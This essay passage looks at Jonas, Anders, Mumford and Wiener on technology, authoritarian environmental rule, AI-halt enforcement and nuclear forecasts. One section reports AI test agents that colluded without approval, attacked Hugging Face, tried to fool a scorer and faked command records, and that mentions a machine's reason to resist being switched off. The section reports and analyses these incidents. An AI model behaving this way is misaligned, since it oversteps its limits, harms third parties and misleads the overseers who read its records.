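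Dinneen replies that Jonas is using the heuristics of fear in the passages on tyranny. On this reading, Jonas describes both a green dictatorship and a ruined planet to frighten people into changing their habits while they can still choose. Dinneen points to Jonas's remark that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He also doubts that a well-informed, well-intentioned tyranny has ever existed.

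Jonas published his ideas openly, which gives this defence some support, because someone preparing a secret deception would be unlikely to describe it in public. He wrote that a "new Machiavelli" would have to teach his methods in secret, but he wrote this in a book that sold well over 100,000 copies in German. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, named the book on television as his holiday reading in 1980.

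But Jonas's later remarks make it hard to believe that he was only issuing a threat. In the interview *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad* (Greisch, Gillen and Jonas, 1991), he called the recent developments in Eastern Europe one of his great surprises and said he had not imagined how wretched the results there would be. In *Responsabilidad y perplejidad* (Jonas, 1994), an interview published after his death, he insisted that he had only "weighed" the advantages of communism, but admitted he had thought a planned economy had a better chance of protecting nature in some respects, because it could hold down consumption. He now accepted that pollution was much worse in the East, and said he still did not really understand why. If he had meant the tyranny only as a threat, its failure to protect nature would not have puzzled him. He seems to have meant it both as a warning and as a serious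 estimate, which proved wrong.

Jonas remained unenthusiastic about democracy. He said that voters would always care more about their jobs and incomes over the next few years than about the future of the planet. He thought a free agreement among all countries would be the best basis for protecting nature, but he saw no way to reach one and no alternative to it. He thought an honest philosopher should admit to being perplexed.

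The noble lie also conflicts with the rest of Jonas's ethics. Dinneen cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari, who calls it self-contradictory to impose by force a responsibility that should come from freedom. Jonas wanted above all to preserve people's capacity for responsibility, but people cannot take responsibility for a decision if their rulers have lied to them about it. A lie might keep the species alive while damaging the "genuine" human life that his imperative is meant to protect.

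### Which governments held back?

In the late 1980s East Germany released about five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and West Germany about one million, although the West had nearly four times as many people. In Soviet Central Asia, planners diverted two rivers to grow cotton, and by the end of the decade the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, had split in two. The planners had the power to overrule private interests, but they used it to meet production targets.

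Part of the answer to Jonas's puzzle is that the rulers punished people for telling them about problems. In 1982 the East German government made environmental data secret, and in 1987 the Stasi raided an environmental library in a Berlin church. Soviet specialists learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, where the flaw contributed to the explosion of April 1986. A tyranny can be well informed only if people dare to report bad news, and few will if they can go to prison for it.

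Dictatorship was only one cause of East Germany's pollution. The country burned brown coal, which is dirty, partly because it was poor and had little other fuel. West Germany had been polluted too. In the early 1980s many West Germans feared that acid rain was killing their forests, and in 1983 the government ordered power stations to clean their smoke. West German sulphur emissions fell by about two thirds in the 1980s. The forests were in less danger than people had feared, but the filters were still worth having.

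This case helps with the "eco-authoritarian dilemma" described in *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023), in which people won't tolerate the measures needed to protect nature. Coronel Tarancón argues, following Jonas, that a scientific picture of the catastrophe can make strict measures look like the lesser evil. That happened in West Germany, and the result was an ordinary regulation that companies could challenge in court. Jonas's phrase "compelled if necessary" therefore doesn't have to mean tyranny, since democracies routinely compel people, for example by making drivers buy catalytic converters.

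In 1991 Jonas gave the birth rate as another example. He thought the world already had too many people, and he did not know how a democracy could persuade couples to stop at two children. China had used force since 1980, with heavy fines, compulsory sterilisations and forced abortions. But China's birth rate had fallen fastest in the 1970s, before the one-child policy, and Thailand's fell nearly as far by 1990 with voluntary family planning. An authoritarian government can also impose a policy based on a bad forecast. More than half of all countries now have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population stable, and China now encourages people to have more children.

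Climate change is a better example for Jonas, since cutting emissions burdens voters now and most of the benefits come later. The richest democracies have cut their emissions more slowly than their own scientists advised. But China, which is authoritarian, emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, more than any other country, so authoritarian rule isn't an obvious solution.

Jonas himself proposed a democratic remedy, telling Greisch that constitutions should protect nature, as they protect human rights, so that governments could not trade it away for short-term gains. Germany added such an article to its constitution in 1994. In 2021 its highest court ruled under that article that a climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030, and parliament tightened the law within months.

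### Two treaties

No single government can protect the atmosphere, so Jonas was right that agreement had to be international. By the time he gave these interviews, governments had reached two useful agreements without a world ruler.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Scientists in St Louis had found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's milk teeth, and tens of thousands of American women had demonstrated against the fallout. President Kennedy also wanted to ban underground tests, but those were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three. So the three governments banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Fallout dropped sharply,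 but both superpowers tested more after 1963 than before, nearly always underground. France and China, which had not signed, tested in the air for years afterwards.

The treaty is good evidence that rivals can restrain a technology when they can monitor each other. The rivals mostly didn't give up a military advantage, so the treaty is weak evidence that they would.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut CFCs, achieved more. At first it required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned them. Countries that joined agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with those that stayed out. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to help them comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The Soviet Union, which on Jonas's theory should have found restraint easier, negotiated an exception for factories in its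 five-year plan at the time.

Outsiders could also detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this without police entering the country, because the gas drifted to instruments elsewhere. The Chinese authorities cracked down and the emissions fell.

But CFCs were easy to regulate. They were a small part of the economy, chemical companies could make money from the substitutes, and no army depended on them. Someone who wants a treaty on AI can't count on any of these advantages.

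### Withdrawal, strikes and violence

Mumford would have objected to the tyranny Jonas discussed for the simpler reason that it would be another megamachine. Loeb explains that Mumford thought the megamachine's power depended on people's belief that it was irresistible and good for them, so they could weaken it by no longer believing this. Mumford recommended that people slow down, drop pointless routines and do more of their own work with small-scale tools they controlled.

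This works best as advice about which technologies to choose. Robert Jungk, the journalist who wrote the introduction to Anders's letters to Eatherly, argued in *The Nuclear State* (1977) that a country with many reactors would need guards, secret files and checks on its workers, because terrorists might steal plutonium. A town powered by solar panels does not need these measures. But withdrawal gives people no way to stop a neighbour who prefers reactors or bombs, and a thousand independent workshops can pollute a river as badly as one factory.

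Anders wanted people to refuse more directly. In a 1963 essay he proposed a "product strike", in which workers and scientists would examine what their work was for and refuse to make instruments of mass destruction. Unlike an ordinary strike for better pay, its aim was that nobody should make the product. Joseph Rotblat did this almost alone when he left the atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse, but the military found other companies to do the work. A product strike can change what one employer does, but it stops the product only if nearly everyone able to make it joins in.

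After Chernobyl, Anders rejected the label of pacifist in *State of Emergency and Self-Defense* (1986), an interview with an imaginary questioner. As Dries (2019) explains in *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung*, Anders argued that radiation doesn't stay where people produce it, so those who build reactors and missiles threaten everybody. Humanity was therefore in a "global emergency" and had a right of self-defence. He thought peaceful protest achieved nothing, so he dismissed happenings as pretend actions. He also thought it senseless to smash machines. He concluded that people may, and perhaps should, kill those who are prepared to kill humanity. He added that the purpose of violence was to bring about a world without it.

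*Gewalt* (Anders, 1987) collects an interview on the subject with replies from public figures. One of the fiercest critics was Horst Mahler, a lawyer and former left-wing militant who later became a neo-Nazi. In an open letter, he called Anders a "desk murderer". The complaint was fair, although Mahler was an odd person to make it.

Anders's premise that peaceful methods had failed was false, and he had evidence of this near his home in Vienna. In a referendum in November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf, not far from the city. A majority of 50.5% voted against it, and the plant never opened. In 1975 protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and that reactor was never built.

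Anders's argument also permits violence by anyone who is frightened enough. Someone who believes AI will kill everyone could use it to justify attacking engineers, and someone who believes only AI can prevent the next plague could use it to justify attacking people who campaign for a halt. Self-defence normally requires an attack that other people can recognise as one. Anders let each person decide alone whether they were under attack, which gives a private citizen more power over life and death than Jonas wanted to give a government.

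### If anyone could build a bomb

Mumford trusted small tools because one person with a loom or a plough can't do much harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if that stopped being true. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Anyone could then make a bomb in a kitchen and destroy a city. Even if only one person in a million wanted to, a country of 100 million would have a hundred such people.

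Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if development continues, people will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have such varied motives that some will always do terrible things.

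To survive an easy bomb, Bostrom argues, governments would need *preventive policing*, which means stopping nearly every offender before they act. In the extreme version he describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can call the police. Software would also blur intimate body parts, hide people's identities until an investigation needed them, and watch the officials. Bostrom admits that the tag's name is deliberately Orwellian. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the system now, and he warns that it could help a tyrant rule the world. Dinneen's defence of Jonas therefore applies to Bostrom too, with better evidence, because Bostrom states his doubts beside the proposal.

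The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody knows whether the urn contains such a ball. The kitchen bomb example shows that survival could require intrusive policing. It doesn't show that AI requires such policing, since only a few companies can make the chips that the most capable models need.

### Who would enforce a halt to AI?

Recent proposals rely on this bottleneck. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Two months later, their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That autumn, the Future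 of Life Institute also collected signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do not rely on a central authority. They expect rival states to spy on one another's AI projects and sabotage any that threatens to give one state control over the others. The slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 were more modest, since each company limited its own training.

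| Proposal | What would be monitored | Who would enforce it | Checks on the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's freedom tags | Everyone's words and actions | Police, under some form of global governance | Blurred recordings; software and people who watch the officials |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced chips, in groups of more than eight | An international authority, with military force as a last resort | The same limits for every country; little detail on controlling the authority |
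| The institute's draft agreement | Chips, large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Members verify one another's compliance; existing safe uses stay legal |
| Future of Life Institute | Not specified | Not specified | Public support needed before the ban ends |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rivals' most advanced projects | Each state, by sabotage | Fear of retaliation |

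The main objection to the stronger proposals is that whoever enforces them would gain enormous power. An authority that decides who may run large numbers of chips could deny computing power to its opponents and make exceptions for its friends. If it kept the best systems for its own use, it would also meet one of the conditions for a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued more generally that communist rulers lost confidence partly because they could compare their countries with richer, freer ones. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television every evening. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours.

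None of the AI proposals requires a world government of that kind. The nearest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material but has no army. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries with nuclear weapons each have a veto. These limits keep the agency from becoming tyrannical, but they also let a determined government escape its control. The agency couldn't stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and testing a bomb four years later. That weakness may be acceptable if one violation adds only a little to the danger. It isn't acceptable if Yudkowsky is right that a single superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the enforcer would then need much more power than the agency has.

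The amount of policing needed also depends on how efficiently people can train AI. The institute's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. About a thousand of the best AI chips of 2023 could do that many in a month, and a thousand chips are fairly hard to hide. But suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After six years it would have fallen by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, and one chip could train an equally capable AI in about six weeks. Inspectors would then have to search offices and homes as well as data centres.

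The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better methods. That is its most troubling part, because inspectors would have to judge what scientists may study and publish, whereas they can count chips without reading anyone's work. But without the restriction, a limit on computing would either lose its effect or require more and more surveillance. Governments that expect to need a limit therefore have a reason to agree on one early, while they can still enforce it by watching a few factories and large buildings.

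## Did the three foresee machines with goals of their own?

Yudkowsky wants a halt because he expects a superhuman AI to pursue aims that nobody meant it to have. Mumford, Anders and Jonas wrote about technology that escapes control, but none of them described this danger. Mumford's Omnicomputer would rule only because people obeyed it. Anders wrote at length about what machines want, but only as a metaphor for what happens when people connect them. Jonas thought a machine could have no aims. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics and whose theory Jonas had attacked, came closer to describing the danger than any of the three.

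### Anders's world-machine

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi extermination camps, and Israel hanged him in 1962. Two years later, in *We sons of Eichmann*, an open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus, Anders warned that the problem had not ended with Eichmann's death. He wrote that people everywhere were in danger of becoming wheels in a world of machines whose effects they could not imagine, so any of them might help with a similar crime without resisting or even noticing. The danger he described requires only people who do their jobs, not machines with goals of their own. Political Theology reads the letter as illustrating what happens when the Promethean gap is exploited in war.

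Anders's *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* (1980) includes two essays, from 1960 and 1969, in which he explains how such a world comes about. A machine works only if somebody maintains it, supplies it with power and materials, takes away what it makes and finds buyers. These services are most reliable when they run as precisely as the machine does, so they tend to become part of a larger machine. The larger machine has its own suppliers and customers, and the process repeats. Anders thought nothing had to stop the process before everything belonged to a single machine. He included offices as well as factories, because he considered a firm's staff, telephones and punched-card equipment to be an apparatus in as literal a sense as a lathe.

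Anders attributed a "will to power" to every machine, but said he was using Nietzsche's phrase as a metaphor. His literal argument is about dependence. A baker may buy a flour mill because late deliveries cost him money, without the oven wanting anything. Anders knew that people's motives were involved, and he accused American arms makers of using false figures about Soviet weapons to sell more of their own. But elsewhere he forgot those motives and treated political totalitarianism as a mere effect of the machines' tendency to expand. He wrote that Nazi stormtroopers who sang of conquering the world were repeating the machines' refrain, which obscures the stormtroopers' own intentions.

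The car industry is a fair test of the theory. By the late 1920s Henry Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit had its own docks, railway, power station, steel mill and glassworks, and Ford was starting a rubber plantation in Brazil. This looks like the growth that Anders described, but the company sold the plantation in 1945 and the steel mill in 1989, when they no longer suited its business. If the drive to expand were insatiable, the company should not have sold them for such reasons. Anders could answer that Ford still needed rubber and steel, so the great machine had only changed owners. That answer is consistent with his claim about dependence, but it describes nothing that resembles a will.

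Anders's best example was a power grid failure in November 1965 that blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Subway trains and lifts stopped with people inside them, while cars kept going because they carried their own fuel. Anders concluded that the more closely machines are joined, the more a breakdown in one endangers the others. He recommended that large systems leave their parts an emergency reserve, and that planners look for the best size rather than the biggest. This is good engineering advice, but it fits badly with his 1960 statement that the machines' struggle to merge could no longer fail, because planners who can choose the size of a power grid are still in charge of it.

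### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas took up the question directly in a 1953 essay on cybernetics, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Ten years earlier Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had proposed a definition of purpose that covered both animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if it was directed at a final state in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. Some devices reach that state by *feedback*, measuring how far off they are and correcting their course. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship does this, so by their definition it has a purpose, as does a cat chasing a mouse.

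Jonas replied that a final state is not a goal. A stone that rolls downhill comes to rest at the bottom, but it was not trying to get there. Feedback gives the torpedo a more complicated path, but the torpedo still only *serves* a purpose, in Jonas's terms. The people who fired it *have* the purpose, which is to sink the ship.

The cat has a purpose because it will starve if it never catches anything. Jonas traced this to metabolism, as he later did in his ethics, because an organism's existence is always at stake. A torpedo can sit unused in storage for ten years without ceasing to exist. He also thought that scientists who reduced all purpose to feedback exempted themselves, since they believed they had written their papers for good reasons.

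Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The meaning of life*, counts reductionism among the basic limits Jonas found in Wiener's cybernetics. Some later biologists reached a view like Jonas's. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, connect his account of natural purposes with the theory of *autopoiesis*, in which a living thing is a system that continually produces itself. They argue that the two ideas developed independently and strengthen each other.

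This gives some support to Jonas's view of organisms, but his view of machines needs more. Even if purposes first arose with metabolism, other things might acquire them later, just as aeroplanes now fly although flight first arose with insects. His contrast between a stored torpedo and a living animal is also less sharp than it looks, because tardigrades, tiny animals that often live in moss, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later. Jonas was right that nothing matters to a torpedo, but he did not show that nothing could ever matter to any machine.

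### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener had meanwhile begun to worry about what purposeful machines might do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He pointed to a checkers program that changed its strategy by studying earlier games. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought the programmer no longer fully controlled it, since he could no longer foresee its tactics.

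Part of the danger was speed, since people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but only after it had finished. Wiener compared the machine's operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, an off switch is little use to people who don't know that they should press it.

Wiener also worried that a machine might do exactly what its makers had asked when they really wanted something else. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. Wiener also expected governments to use learning machines in nuclear war. They would have to train the machines on war games because they could not train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the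 country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He therefore wanted people to make sure that they had given a machine "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Jonas could have agreed. But the objection misses Wiener's main point. The bottles pile up whether or not the factory has a will, because what the owner told the machine to do differs from what he wanted.

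Wiener also went beyond this argument by comparing intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The comparison suggests a machine with wishes of its own, but Wiener did not explain where it would get them. A factory has no wishes before somebody programs it, unlike a slave, who had them before he was enslaved. Wiener's best argument therefore still concerns a purpose that people supplied and got wrong.

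### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to get into a program through one particular weakness, and other methods were not supposed to count. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Within days, hundreds of the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

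Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Without anyone's approval, about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent with an impossible task started the main message board by asking for help. It later passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and more time and gave assignments to many others. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

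The group had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But most of the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any that had cheated, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had full marks just by handing in the answers.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check them closely. The model was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

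The help that agents gave one another is harder to explain as the result of a badly stated task. Many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from them. Others urged one agent to end its run early for such an experiment while it still had a very large budget left. It concluded that its own chances were probably near zero anyway and that the sacrifice was rational.

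Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this improper. But most carried on, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent that carried on gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anders, who wrote to Klaus Eichmann about people who go along with the machine, would have found this familiar. His lesson from the blackout also applies, since a discovery by one agent spread quickly to hundreds of others. However, he expected people to join machines together, and here people had tried to keep the agents apart.

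### Did it matter whose purpose it was?

Jonas's distinction was useless to the people who had to stop the attack. Hugging Face's engineers needed to lock the agents out, and they would have done the same if the intruders had been human criminals or a simple computer virus. Similarly, knowing that a torpedo has no purpose doesn't help the captain it is chasing, who should assume that it will turn when he turns.

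The same is true of prediction. Someone who knew only the agents' instructions would have expected them to stay within the task, but could have guessed that they would look for the scorer by assuming that they wanted a passing score and would do almost anything to get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*, and thought it was justified whenever it works, whatever the thing is made of.

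The incident also creates a difficulty for Jonas that the torpedo does not. If a machine only serves purposes, somebody must have those purposes. The torpedo serves its crew, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, and cheating would have spoiled the test. Jonas could borrow Wiener's answer and say that the agents served a poor imitation of what OpenAI wanted. He could say much the same about their loyalty to one another, because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That may well be correct, but if "serving a purpose" includes breaking into another company's computers against the wishes of everyone concerned, the claim that machines only serve purposes is not reassuring.

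The best argument for the distinction is that it affects what people should do next. A prisoner who digs a tunnel wants to be free, and if the guards fill it in, he will try something else. If the agents had no such stake in the outcome, their conduct came from their training and their tasks, and engineers can change both. They could remove the impossible tasks, reward agents for reporting that a task cannot be done, and reconsider how they teach agents to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues' observations mostly fit this view, because the agents were trying to pass a test or help others pass it, and a prisoner would seldom give up his own escape to help someone else pass a test.

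Yet training can also produce a goal that an agent carries from one task to the next, and such a goal would be very hard to remove by changing the test. Engineers therefore need to know whether a goal persists, as well as whether anything is at stake for the agent. They could test this by giving agents tasks that are all solvable, with no score to gain, and seeing whether they still formed groups and broke rules for one another. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, which makes it more urgent to find out whether such goals persist.

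People can be responsible for the agents they launch even if those agents have purposes of their own, just as a dog's owner is responsible if he lets it loose in a playground. This weakens an argument that Jonas's defenders might also make, that his distinction keeps the blame where it belongs, with the people who launched the agents.

The distinction matters more for what people owe the agents. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. If Jonas was right, this harmed nobody, and OpenAI may stop as many agents as it likes. But if an agent could have something at stake, shutting down hundreds would need at least some thought. The incident doesn't settle whether an agent could. An agent that writes about sacrifice may only be using words it learned from people. Its willingness to end its run doesn't prove that it had nothing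 to lose either, since a worker bee has a life to lose and will still die to defend the hive.

A machine with nothing at stake may still resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not care about itself. Something similar happened with the agents' records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked entries to make it appear that they ran one command when they actually ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, but people were reading the same transcripts, and a larger forgery would have misled them too.

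## How did forecasts of nuclear self-destruction turn out?

The kind of nuclear war that Wiener feared has not yet happened, with or without machines in charge. No country has used a nuclear weapon against another since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

Many thoughtful people expected something much worse than what happened. Whether they were wrong depends on what they predicted. Some set a deadline, some set none, and others only described what would happen if governments carried on as they were.

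### Missed deadlines

In "The Future of Mankind" (1950), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would end with human life extinct, the survivors of a catastrophe reduced to barbarism, or a single world government in control of all the major weapons. The century ended with about six billion people, more than twice as many as in 1950, and nearly 200 separate governments. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Russell issued a leaflet telling people in Britain that they would die within weeks, but the crisis ended a few days later.

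In December 1960, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made a prediction that people still quote, in a talk to American scientists titled *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty only if there was no agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race sped up, and other countries joined it. If governments instead restricted their weapons, starting with a test ban, he saw only a limited risk.

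Because of the partial test ban of 1963, Snow's forecast was not, strictly speaking, wrong. But the superpowers went on testing underground, China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled during the 1960s. This was much closer to the future Snow warned about than to the one he recommended, yet no bomb went off outside a test. The nearest thing to such an explosion happened in January 1966, when an American bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium over the fields, but there was no nuclear explosion.

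Snow was wrong to put a ten-year limit on his forecast, because his argument didn't support one. He said scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. That is reasonable over a long enough period. But a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a risk of about 37% every year, and Snow gave no reason to think the risk was anywhere near that high.

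### Warnings without a date

In "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!" (1946), Mumford wrote that America's leaders were carrying out a series of acts that would eventually destroy mankind. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. In 1947 he described several possible futures, including one in which nobody used the bomb again but the fear of attack still ruined ordinary life.

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had taught Hannah Arendt, argued in his 1958 book on the atom bomb that humanity would perish unless people changed morally and politically. His forecast is hard to judge because he set no deadline and it is unclear whether people have changed as much as he thought necessary.

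Anders made several claims about the bomb, and only some of them are forecasts. His 1956 essay on the hydrogen bomb divides history into three chapters. The first is "All men are mortal". The second, "All men are exterminable", began with the Nazi death camps, where he thought natural death had disappeared. The third is "Mankind as a whole is exterminable".

The last title describes a possibility, so years of peace can't refute it. It could still be false if nuclear weapons can't kill everyone. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That would be the worst disaster in history, but nearly three billion people would survive. Anders may have been right that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction, but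 he treated this as obvious when scientists still can't establish it.

Anders also thought the danger would last for ever. *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019), a Spanish edition of theses he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959, calls the period since Hiroshima the "Last Age", however long it lasts, because people can't lose the ability to destroy themselves. This view, too, is compatible with any number of years without a nuclear catastrophe. He distinguished this "time of the end" from the "end of time", the catastrophe itself, and thought people should prolong the "time of the end" as long as possible.

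Elsewhere Anders did make forecasts. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age* ends with a conditional one, that "we are lost" unless all mankind understands that it must resolve never to use the bomb. He went further in *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019), an essay from his 1972 collection *Endzeit und Zeitenende*, where he called the apocalypse "technically possible and even probable". In a 1982 introduction, which the website Aphelis quotes in French, he recalled realising in the early 1950s that a repetition of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was probable as well as possible. That is a much smaller claim than predicting an apocalypse, because one bomb on one city would make it true.

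| Forecast | Deadline or condition | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mumford, 1946: American policy will destroy mankind | "Eventually" | Open |
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Anders, 1957: we are lost | Unless mankind resolves never to use the bomb | Open |
| Jaspers, 1958: humanity will perish | Unless people change morally and politically | Open |
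| Snow, 1960: some bombs will go off | By 1970, without a test ban and with a faster, wider arms race | Conditions partly met; no explosion |
| Russell, 1962: people in Britain will die | Within weeks | Wrong |
| Anders, 1972: the apocalypse is probable | None | Hasn't happened |
| Anders, 1982, recalling the 1950s: another Hiroshima is probable | None | Hasn't happened |

The forecasts that gave dates did badly. The others haven't been proven wrong, mainly because they gave no dates, so they deserve little credit. Without a date, a forecast also can't help anyone decide when to act.

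These forecasts are not a fair sample of what people expected, because writers remember the alarming forecasts and forget the calm ones. In March 1955 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that safety might turn out to be "the sturdy child of terror", meaning that the fear of retaliation might prevent war. His forecast has held up better than Russell's so far, though the absence of nuclear war doesn't prove that fear of retaliation was the reason.

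### What does the Doomsday Clock measure?

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later it began publishing the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. In 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen devices, the *Bulletin* set the clock to two minutes to midnight. Its editor wrote that a few more swings of the pendulum would bring atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago". The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced in January that the clock had been set to 85 seconds, the closest yet.

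The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the Doomsday Clock as an indicator of the world's vulnerability, so the 1953 setting doesn't count as a failed forecast. The magazine has never published a scale for converting minutes into probabilities. The current setting of 85 seconds to midnight is a twelfth of the 17 minutes set in 1991, but nobody at the magazine claims that the danger is now twelve times as great.

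The clock's scope has also widened, which makes its settings harder to compare. In 1953 it was about nuclear war, whereas the 2026 statement also covers climate change, engineered diseases, AI and "mirror life", proposed synthetic bacteria that might escape the normal controls on growth. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the magazine could respond. It records how worried a group of experts were, often with good reason, but it doesn't measure how likely a war is.

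### How close did it come?

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it had fallen 83%, to about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and the recent ones consist of dismantling warheads already retired by the armed forces. The number available for use has begun to rise again, by about 130 in a year, to roughly 9,745, of which about 2,100 are ready for use at short notice.

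New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). Governments have also carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and fallout from some of them made people ill.

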